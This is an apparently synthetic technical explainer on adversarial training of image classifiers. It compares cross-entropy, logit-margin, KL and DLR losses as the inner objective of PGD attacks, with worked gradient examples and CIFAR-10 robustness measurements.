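# Choosing the inner loss in adversarial training: cross-entropy, logit margin or KL divergence

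## How adversarial training works and where the inner loss enters

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. Ordinary training fits a network to labelled examples as they are. Adversarial training first searches for a small change to each input that does the most damage to the network's answer, then fits the network to the altered input under its original label. The search, called an attack, tries to increase the inner loss, and the weight update tries to reduce the outer loss. Most researchers use the same function for both, though the procedure doesn't require it.

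### Classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. The model predicts that class. The simplest way to grade a prediction is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average over a set of images is the error rate.

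An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier that had the right answer now gives a wrong one. The allowed changes are usually defined by a set $S$ of perturbations $\delta$. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and allows every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also includes in the definition of $S$ the requirement that the altered image be valid, with every value between 0 and 1. The radius is small enough that the true label should not change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls robustness to such perturbations necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair because a real adversary can do more than make small changes to pixels.

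### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training problem its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For one image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximisation selects the allowed perturbation with the highest loss $L$. The outer minimisation selects weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If the true maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it. Finding that maximum is NP-hard, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) points out, so in practice adversarial training relies on an approximate attack.

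The 0-1 loss measures errors directly, but a gradient-based attack cannot use it as $L$ because its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero wherever it exists. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4.0 and its nearest rival 3.0. A change to the image that brings them to 3.6 and 3.4 shrinks the gap from 1.0 to 0.2, yet the 0-1 loss stays at zero. It jumps to one only when the rival overtakes the true class, so the attack has no gradient to follow toward that point.

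Adversarial training usually replaces the classification error with a surrogate loss, which is a smooth function. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, observe that this substitution affects the weight update and the attack differently. A good surrogate for the weight update is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, such as cross-entropy scaled by a constant, because lowering the bound also limits the error. But an attack that raises the bound isn't guaranteed to cause an error, since the bound can become very high while the network's answer is still correct. Only experiments can show how often this happens in real networks, but the possibility is reason enough to choose the inner loss separately from the loss used to update the weights.

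### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$ inside $S$ and repeats one update $K$ times (here $K$ counts steps, not classes):

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \ell_{\mathrm{in}}(\delta^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the inner loss at the perturbed image and $\alpha$ is the step size. Although the method is called gradient descent, the attack performs ascent because it increases the inner loss. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise that loss. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\alpha$. This is the steepest ascent direction under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The projection then clips each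 entry of the perturbation to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ and each pixel value to the valid range.

Because each step uses only the signs of the gradient, two inner losses move the same perturbation differently only where their gradients have different signs. Multiplying an inner loss by a positive constant therefore changes nothing, unless the gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

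On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 attack steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Gowal and colleagues used 10 steps of the same size. Crossing the allowed range from edge to edge takes 8 steps, so both attacks have about enough steps to reach any point in it. Gowal and colleagues add that using fewer than 7 steps often yields a network whose gradients mislead attacks, unless one takes special care, and that using more than 10 brought no significant gain.

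To test how well such a short search works, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much better maxima. Because they recorded cross-entropy losses, the experiment shows that PGD reliably increases cross-entropy, but not whether increasing a different function would have found more errors.

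PGD is a multi-step attack. Its single-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one sign step of size $\epsilon$. FGSM needs far less computation, but training on it can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked a network trained on FGSM whose accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training set), even as it continued to resist FGSM. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. It is a good reason to compare inner losses under multi-step training, where such a collapse is less likely to obscure the effect of the loss.

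### One batch, step by step

In the setup of Gowal and colleagues, a batch holds 128 images and training runs for 200 epochs, about 78,000 weight updates in all. With cross-entropy as the outer loss, each update goes like this:

1. Load 128 images with their labels, apply random crops and flips, and draw a random starting perturbation for each image.
2. Run the network on the perturbed images, compute the inner loss, and backpropagate to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. Take a sign step and project. Do this ten times.
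3. Freeze the resulting perturbation $\hat\delta$. From here on it is a constant, and no gradient flows back through the ten steps that produced it.
4. Run the network on $x + \hat\delta$, compute the outer loss, backpropagate to the weights, and update them once. Discard the perturbations and load the next batch.

That makes eleven forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one.

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify freezing $\hat\delta$ even though the perturbation depends on the weights. If $\hat\delta$ maximises the loss, then a small step that lowers the loss at $\hat\delta$ also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because they contain non-smooth units and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The argument also requires the attack and the weight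 update to use the same loss, so it no longer applies if only the inner loss is changed. Training may still work well in that case, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Two places for a loss

A loss function enters this loop twice, in the attack steps and in the weight update. The general algorithm that Zhao and colleagues give for adversarial training accordingly has one slot for an attack loss and another for a training loss. For the attack slot, Gowal and colleagues compare three candidates:

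- cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class;
- the margin loss, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, often called the Carlini-Wagner loss;
- the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image, which does not use the label at all.

The two main outer losses in this literature are AT and TRADES. AT, short for plain adversarial training, is cross-entropy on the perturbed images. TRADES is cross-entropy on the clean images plus a weighted KL term. Each pair is named by its outer loss and then its inner loss, so AT-margin means a network trained to minimise cross-entropy on images from an attack that maximises the margin.

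Researchers are still proposing new inner losses. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, includes an attack that maximises the sum of cross-entropy and KL divergence.

### Measuring the finished network

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in $S$. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of realistic size, so researchers report accuracy under a particular attack. Croce and colleagues explain that this is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

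The bound can change considerably with the attack, so a robust accuracy is almost meaningless unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

To get comparable numbers, most of the field now uses AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks, each on the images that the previous ones failed on, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises the DLR loss, a margin divided by another gap between logits. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted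 class, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers with AutoAttack, and for 13 of them the robust accuracy was more than ten points lower than the original papers had reported.

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy on the test set, measured under 10-step PGD, peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It had dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarial training examples kept decreasing. Rice and colleagues found this pattern, called robust overfitting, on four datasets and with both TRADES and plain adversarial training.

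Their remedy is early stopping. They hold out some training images, measure robust accuracy on them during training, and keep the weights from the best point. With 1,000 held-out images, a small network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen using the test set itself. They argued that early stopping alone could match virtually all the gains that newer methods had reported over plain PGD training, though Gowal and colleagues later disputed this for TRADES. Either way, an eight-point drop from training too long could easily hide the effect of changing the inner loss.

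### The usual test bed

Nearly all the comparisons use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The test set contains 10,000 of them. The standard radius is 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to about 3% of its range. The networks are mostly ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, and the larger WideResNets. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers, ten times the basic width and 36 million parameters. This setting is old but still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 at this radius.

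*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the 98 models on the public RobustBench leaderboard for this setting. On average they reach 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. Results near the top depend heavily on scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% robust accuracy, and according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), that model required 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Testing a grid of inner losses at that size would take a very large amount of compute, and comparing leaderboard entries would not isolate the effect of the loss, because the entries also differ in data and architecture.

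The informative experiments therefore change only the inner loss. With cross-entropy as both the inner and outer loss and no extra data, the WideResNet-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues averages 50.8% robust accuracy over ten training runs, measured with a combination of AutoAttack and a further margin-based attack. Replacing only the loss that the ten attack steps maximize, while keeping the architecture, data, radius, number of steps, outer loss and stopping rule fixed, tests whether the inner loss alone makes the network more robust, less robust or neither. The inner loss can affect the finished network only through the perturbations the network trains on.

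## Computing the three losses and the directions they give

Each attack step starts from the logits of the perturbed image. Write $z$ for the logits of the clean image and $z'$ for those of the perturbed one, with softmax probabilities $p$ and $p'$, and let $y$ be the true class. Whatever the inner loss $\ell$, the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to one pixel value $\delta_j$ as

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \frac{\partial z'_i}{\partial \delta_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z'_i}.$$

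The derivatives $\partial z'_i / \partial \delta_j$ depend on the network and the image, but not on the inner loss. The choice of loss affects only the weights $w_i$, one for each class. On CIFAR-10, the loss therefore affects the direction in which the 3,072 pixel values move only through ten weights.

### The three formulas

In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p'_y = -z'_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z'_j}.$$

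The margin loss compares two logits directly:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{M}} = \max_{i \neq y} z'_i - z'_y.$$

It is negative while the network is right and positive once a wrong class has overtaken the true one.

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who used it to break defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network predict a chosen target class $t$, and they compared seven objective functions for the job. The usual choice among the seven is

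$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z'_i - z'_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

which the attack minimises. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains the constant $\kappa$ as a minimum confidence: the objective stops falling once the target leads every other class by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the altered image barely crosses the boundary, and another slight change may undo the error.

Adversarial training has no target class, so $y$ replaces $t$ in the formula, and the attack maximises the result instead of minimising it. The floor $-\kappa$ is usually dropped too, because the perturbation radius already limits the attack, and the attack can use its remaining steps to widen the margin once it has found an error. Some papers define the margin as the true logit minus the largest wrong logit, so it is worth checking the sign before copying code.

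The KL inner loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

It is zero when the two predictions are equal and positive otherwise. Since it needs no label, it also works on unlabelled images.

In code, the three attacks differ only in the line of the PGD loop that computes the loss `L`:

```
p = softmax(model(x)), held constant        # once per image, only for KL
z = model(x_adv)                            # at every attack step
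cross-entropy:  L = logsumexp(z) - z[y]
margin:         L = max(z without entry y) - z[y]
KL:             L = sum(p * (log(p) - log_softmax(z)))
```

### The gradients at the logits

Croce and Hein write out the cross-entropy gradient, and the other two follow from the same calculus. The derivation needs one fact about softmax, where $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial \log p'_k}{\partial z'_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = k] - p'_i.$$

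Setting $k = y$ and changing the sign gives the cross-entropy weights $w_i = p'_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$, the perturbed prediction minus the one-hot label (a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere).

For KL, the clean prediction $p$ is a constant, so only $-\sum_k p_k \log p'_k$ varies. Its derivative with respect to logit $i$ is $-\sum_k p_k(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - p'_i)$, which simplifies to $w_i = p'_i - p_i$ because the $p_k$ sum to one. The KL inner loss is therefore cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label, minus a constant. It would be identical to cross-entropy with the true label if the network were completely certain of the right answer on the clean image.

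For the margin, let $r$ be the wrong class with the largest logit. Then $w_r = 1$, $w_y = -1$ and every other weight is zero.

All three sets of weights sum to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves each loss unchanged.

### A worked example

Take three classes, with class 1 the true one. The clean logits are $(3, 0, 1)$ and the perturbed logits, partway through an attack, are $(2, 1, 0)$. Softmax turns them into

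$$p \approx (0.844,\ 0.042,\ 0.114), \qquad p' \approx (0.665,\ 0.245,\ 0.090).$$

The network still classifies the input correctly, but with less confidence, and class 2 has replaced class 3 as the highest-scoring wrong class. Raising the value of one pixel, A, changes the three logits at rates $(0, -1, 4)$, and raising the value of another, B, changes them at rates $(1, 0.95, 0)$. The gradient for each pixel is the sum of its three rates, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

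| Inner loss | Weights on the three logits | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (-0.335, 0.245, 0.090) | +0.115, step up | -0.102, step down |
| Margin | (-1, 1, 0) | -1.000, step down | -0.050, step down |
| KL | (-0.179, 0.203, -0.024) | -0.299, step down | +0.014, step up |

On pixel A, a step up slightly lowers the logit of class 2, the nearest rival, and greatly raises that of class 3. Cross-entropy gives class 3 a weight of 0.090, and four times that outweighs the decrease from class 2. The margin gives class 3 no weight. KL gives it a slightly negative weight because class 3's probability has already dropped from 0.114 to 0.090, and a further drop would increase the divergence.

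Raising pixel B raises the true class's logit slightly faster than the nearest rival's, which makes the network more confident in the right answer. The cross-entropy and margin steps therefore lower the pixel, but the KL step raises it, again because of class 3, which loses still more probability when the other two logits rise. The KL gradient is only 0.014, but a sign step moves the pixel as far as it would for a gradient of 100.

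### Cross-entropy is a smoothed margin

A rearrangement of the cross-entropy formula shows exactly where it departs from the margin:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\tilde m}\big), \qquad \tilde m = \log \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z'_i} \; - \; z'_y.$$

The quantity $\tilde m$ is the margin loss with a smooth maximum (log-sum-exp) instead of the ordinary one. Cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{\tilde m})$, which increases with $\tilde m$, so the two losses have the same gradient signs, at least in exact arithmetic. A PGD attack on cross-entropy therefore takes the same steps as an attack on this smoothed margin.

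The weights of $\tilde m$ are $-1$ on the true class and $q_i = p'_i / (1 - p'_y)$ on each wrong class. In the example they are $(-1, 0.731, 0.269)$. Both losses therefore push the true logit down with weight 1. The margin puts all the upward weight on the wrong class with the largest logit, whereas cross-entropy divides it among the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities.

With only two classes there is nothing to share. The single wrong class has $q_r = 1$, and cross-entropy and margin give the same sign step at every pixel. The same holds in the limit for any number of classes when all the probability lies on the true class and one rival. Outside that case, write $a_i$ for the derivative of logit $i$ with respect to the pixel. The margin gradient is $a_r - a_y$, and the gradient of $\tilde m$ is

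$$(a_r - a_y) + \sum_{i \neq y, r} q_i\,(a_i - a_r).$$

The two steps differ only if the sum has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude. For pixel A, the first term is $-1$ and the sum is $0.269 \times 5 \approx 1.34$, which is just large enough to make the steps differ. The steps probably differ more often on images where the network gives several classes similar probabilities than on images with one obvious rival class.

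The values of the two losses are also fairly close. With ten classes, $\tilde m$ is at least the margin and exceeds it by at most $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, with the maximum reached when all nine wrong logits are equal. Because of this gap, an attack can increase cross-entropy by raising many wrong logits without any of them exceeding the correct one.

### The jump when the best wrong class changes

The ordinary maximum has a kink wherever two wrong classes tie. Suppose the logits respond linearly to pixel A, and moving it by $h$ gives $(2,\ 1-h,\ 4h)$. Class 3 overtakes class 2 at $h = 0.2$, where the margin weights jump from $(-1, 1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0, 1)$ and the gradient for the pixel jumps from $-1$ to $+4$. Cross-entropy also has a lowest point along this line, at $h \approx -0.08$, but its weights change smoothly there.

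An attack starting at $h = 0$ moves down under the margin loss and up under cross-entropy. In this linear example, the upward path reaches an error at $h = 0.5$, where class 3 ties with the true class, while the downward path reaches one at $h = -1$. If the pixel can move only 0.3 either way, neither path produces an error, but the downward path ends with a smaller gap between the true class and its rival. So the better direction depends on how far the attack can go, and a single gradient contains no information about that distance.

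Because the attack increases the loss, it moves away from the kink instead of crossing it repeatedly. The wrong class that leads early on therefore tends to extend its lead. This can happen with cross-entropy too. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on an untargeted loss that starts towards one class and misses an adversarial example in another class whose boundary is closer. Random restarts help, as does attacking each wrong class in turn, but both multiply the computation needed for every training batch.

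### What is peculiar to KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two predictions matters, and papers differ on it. Gowal and colleagues write the TRADES term with the perturbed prediction first. In the original TRADES paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) use a general loss of the two outputs and remark that one can exchange them.

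The code computes $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$, clean relative to perturbed, as in the formula given above, even though it passes the perturbed prediction first. Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, reimplements the TRADES attack by calling PyTorch's KL function with the perturbed log-probabilities as the first argument and the clean probabilities as the second. A version of the TRADES loop that a user posted in the forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1* has the same order. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the function computes target × (log target − input), where the input is the first argument and the target the second, and this order differs from the standard notation.

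Differentiating the reverse KL divergence $D$ in the same way gives the weights $p'_i\,(\log(p'_i/p_i) - D)$. In the worked example these are $(-0.326, 0.370, -0.044)$, an exact multiple of the KL weights in the table, so every pixel would move the same way under either order. This happens because the logits of classes 1 and 3 both fell by exactly 1. In general the two orders can disagree, so anyone reimplementing TRADES should choose between them deliberately.

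KL also has zero gradient at the clean image, where $p' = p$ and every weight is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so an attack started there would never move. Zhang and colleagues point out that the clean image is a global minimiser of the inner objective, and they start the attack by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness level, while the attack radius is 0.031. Such faint noise is enough because even the first sign step has full length. Cross-entropy and margin generally have a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so a random start is useful for them but not required.

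The noise also does more than get the attack moving. Let $d_i = z'_i - z_i$ be the change in each logit. For small changes, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \,(d_i - \bar d\,)^2, \qquad \bar d = \sum_i p_i d_i.$$

This is half the variance of the logit changes $d_i$, weighted by the clean prediction. Reversing the sign of every $d_i$ leaves it unchanged, so close to the clean image the KL loss is nearly the same for a change that makes the correct class less likely and for the opposite change. The random start determines which of the two the attack follows.

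The effect is clearest with two classes, where the KL weights on the true and the wrong class are $(p_y - p'_y)$ times $(-1, 1)$. If the noise has lowered the probability of the true class, the attack moves in the same direction as with the margin loss. If the noise has raised it, every pixel moves the opposite way, and the network becomes increasingly confident in the right answer. In a linear two-class model with symmetric noise, this happens for half of all starts. Real networks are nonlinear and have more classes, so the proportion could be quite different and has to be measured.

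The loss can also be high far from the clean image for the wrong reason. Compare two possible outcomes for the clean logits $(3, 0, 1)$:

| Perturbed logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.408 | -1 | 0.154 |
| (5, 0, 1) | 0.025 | -4 | 0.167 |

In the second row, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.976, up from 0.844. Cross-entropy and margin both rate this as the much weaker attack, but KL rates it as slightly stronger.

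This concern is limited because raising the true logit a long way adds only $1 - p_y$ to the KL loss per unit, about 0.16 here, whereas raising the logit of class 2 eventually adds 0.96 per unit. If the perturbation can raise either logit, the largest KL values are therefore in the direction of misclassification, especially when the clean prediction is confident and correct. A local search may still miss them if it starts by raising the true logit.

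When the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, cross-entropy and margin push the prediction further from the label. KL pushes it away from the network's original, incorrect prediction, which can move it towards the true class.

### Scaling the logits

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant $c$ does not change any prediction, but unlike multiplying the loss by a constant, it can change the attack's steps. This is because it changes the softmax probabilities, and therefore the cross-entropy weights.

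Multiplying the perturbed logits $(2, 1, 0)$ by $c$ makes the ratio of the class 3 weight to the class 2 weight $e^{-c}$. At $c = 1$ the ratio is 0.37, and the cross-entropy step increases pixel A. The step reverses once $c$ exceeds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, where the ratio falls below one quarter, so making the logits 40% larger is enough to change the attack's direction on this pixel. For large $c$, cross-entropy puts almost all the positive weight on class 2, and its direction approaches that of the margin. As $c$ approaches zero, the weights approach $(-\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, and the attack pushes both wrong classes up almost equally.

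The weights also get smaller as $c$ grows, which matters in floating-point arithmetic. At $c = 10$ the first two are about $-0.00005$ and $0.00005$. Croce and Hein note that when $p'_y$ is close to 1 the whole gradient is close to zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most training code uses, with two classes, a lead of about 17 for the true logit rounds $p'_y$ to 1, which makes the true-class weight exactly zero. The rival's weight stays above zero until the lead is somewhere near 100. Between these two leads, the attack still raises the rival's logit but no longer lowers the true one. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) identifies such rounding and underflow errors as a fundamental reason why gradient-based attacks misjudge robustness.

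Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 classifier by running 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the attack work and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a TRADES-trained network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and the network's accuracy under PGD changed considerably over that range.

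This is mostly a problem when evaluating networks, but it can arise in training. Xu and colleagues argue that a network may respond to adversarial examples by enlarging the weights of its last layer, which raises the logits and can make the gradient vanish. An attack that uses cross-entropy would then weaken even if its settings stayed the same.

KL has the same weakness when both predictions put nearly all their probability on the same class, since $p' - p$ is then close to zero in every entry. The margin weights stay at $-1$ and $1$ whatever the probabilities are. But Croce and Hein warn that the margin loss is not scale-invariant either, and that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient. Sign steps remove the scale factor, so rescaling would hide the gradient only if the factor were extreme enough to cause overflow or underflow by itself.

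### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove even that dependence. Sort the perturbed logits in decreasing order and write $z'_{\pi_1}, z'_{\pi_2}, z'_{\pi_3}, \dots$ for the sorted values. Then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z'_i - z'_y}{z'_{\pi_1} - z'_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the margin loss. Scaling all logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, and shifting all logits equally changes neither, so the ratio stays the same. It lies between $-1$ and $0$ for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the network is wrong. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, still use the formula unchanged in an attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR.

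DLR's denominator removes the scale of the logits, but it also has a gradient, so it can change the direction of the attack. For the logits $(2, 1, 0)$ the loss is $-0.5$, and differentiating the ratio gives the weights $(-0.25, 0.5, -0.25)$, so the attack lowers the third class as well as the true one. It steps down on pixel A, as the margin does, but up on pixel B, unlike the margin. Moving pixel B up by 1 gives the logits $(3, 1.95, 0)$. The true class now leads by 1.05 instead of 1, yet DLR rises from $-0.5$ to $-0.35$ because the lead has shrunk relative to the spread of the top three logits. Croce and Hein say the denominator is meant to favour points where the top two logits are close together and the third is lower.

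The ratio needs at least three classes. If the true class ranks third, the numerator equals the denominator, so the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. This is harmless for an attack that only has to produce an error, but an attack meant to make training examples as hard as possible can get stuck there. Croce and Hein also define a targeted version with $z'_t - z'_y$ in the numerator, replacing $z'_{\pi_3}$ in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth logits so that the loss cannot become constant.

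### Margins on probabilities

One can also compute the margin after the softmax, as $\max_{i \neq y} p'_i - p'_y$. This value is easy to interpret because it lies between $-1$ and $1$, and it has the same sign as the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner included an objective of this kind among their seven.

The gradient is another matter. If $m$ denotes the probability margin, the chain rule gives the weights

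$$w_r = p'_r(1 - m), \qquad w_y = -p'_y(1 + m), \qquad w_i = -p'_i\, m \ \text{ for the other classes.}$$

In the example, the probability margin's weights are about $(-0.386, 0.348, 0.038)$, and both pixels step down, as they do for the logit margin. All of these weights tend to zero as the network's probability for the right class approaches 1, so the probability margin brings back the vanishing gradient that the logit margin avoids. They also tend to zero as the probability for a wrong class approaches 1, which does not happen with cross-entropy. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends objectives on the logits because logits mostly vary linearly, whereas the loss value can vary exponentially. A paper that reports training with "the margin loss" should therefore state whether the margin is between logits or probabilities.

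Sriramanan and colleagues still use the probability version of the margin in their guided attack, with an added term, $\lambda \,\|p' - p\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the perturbed and the clean prediction. The gradient of this term weights each class by how far its probability has already moved, an effect they compare to momentum. They reduce $\lambda$ linearly to zero during the attack, so the last steps follow the margin alone. Like KL, the added term has zero gradient at the clean image. The attack starts by shifting every pixel value up or down at random by the full radius, so the first step is taken well away from the clean image.

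## Which loss finds more errors in a fixed model

Researchers usually try a margin loss in training because it often makes a stronger attack on a trained network with fixed weights. For most CIFAR networks, attacking the margin gives a lower measured robust accuracy than attacking cross-entropy. The claim that the margin also produces better training images needs its own evidence.

In principle, the margin has a clear advantage over cross-entropy. Croce and Hein point out that if any allowed perturbation causes an error, the highest margin in the allowed set is positive. A perfect search on the margin would therefore find an error whenever one exists, but a perfect search on cross-entropy might not. Suppose class 1 is the true class and an attack can reach two points, with logits $(2, 1.9, 1.9)$ and $(2, 2.1, 0)$. Only the second point is an error, but cross-entropy is 1.03 at the first and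 0.81 at the second, so a perfect search on cross-entropy would choose the first. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a classifier with two input values for which the exact maximum of cross-entropy is a correctly classified point and the maximum of the margin is an error.

PGD is far from a perfect search, though, so the size of the advantage on real networks has to come from measurement.

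### Measurements on robust networks

Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared losses inside APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD. In their main comparison, they ran each attack on eight robust WideResNets with 100 gradient steps and one start per image. Their margin-type loss was DLR. They also tested two hybrids, which use one loss to initialise the attack and the other for the main loop, and a targeted DLR attack, which targets several wrong classes one at a time. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four WideResNet-28-10 networks at a radius of 8/255.

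| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | DLR, then cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 69.55 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 43.01 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 67.51 | 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 36.45 | 31.28 |

On CIFAR-10, switching from cross-entropy to DLR finds errors on about 200 more of the 10,000 test images. The difference is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100. The targeted attack is the strongest in every row, but on the CIFAR-10 network it took 1,938 seconds, against about 275 for each of the others. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR finds more than half of the extra errors that the targeted attack finds over DLR alone, in about the same time as DLR alone.

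Because of DLR's denominator, these figures don't directly show how the plain logit margin would perform. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested the plain margin on what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network, as the architecture and the clean accuracy of 92.44% both match. After 100 steps of PGD, the network's accuracy was 70.31% with cross-entropy, 68.31% with DLR and 68.22% with the logit margin. The two margin-type losses performed almost equally, and both lowered accuracy by about two points more than cross-entropy did.

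### Early steps and late steps

In every row of the table, an attack that uses cross-entropy and then DLR is stronger than one that uses DLR alone, while the reverse order is weaker. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy suits the start of the attack and DLR suits the main optimisation.

The reason may be that cross-entropy's gradient raises all the wrong logits, so the first steps don't commit the attack to whichever class is the runner-up on the clean image. Late in the attack, usually only one class boundary is within reach, so raising the logits of other classes doesn't help. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

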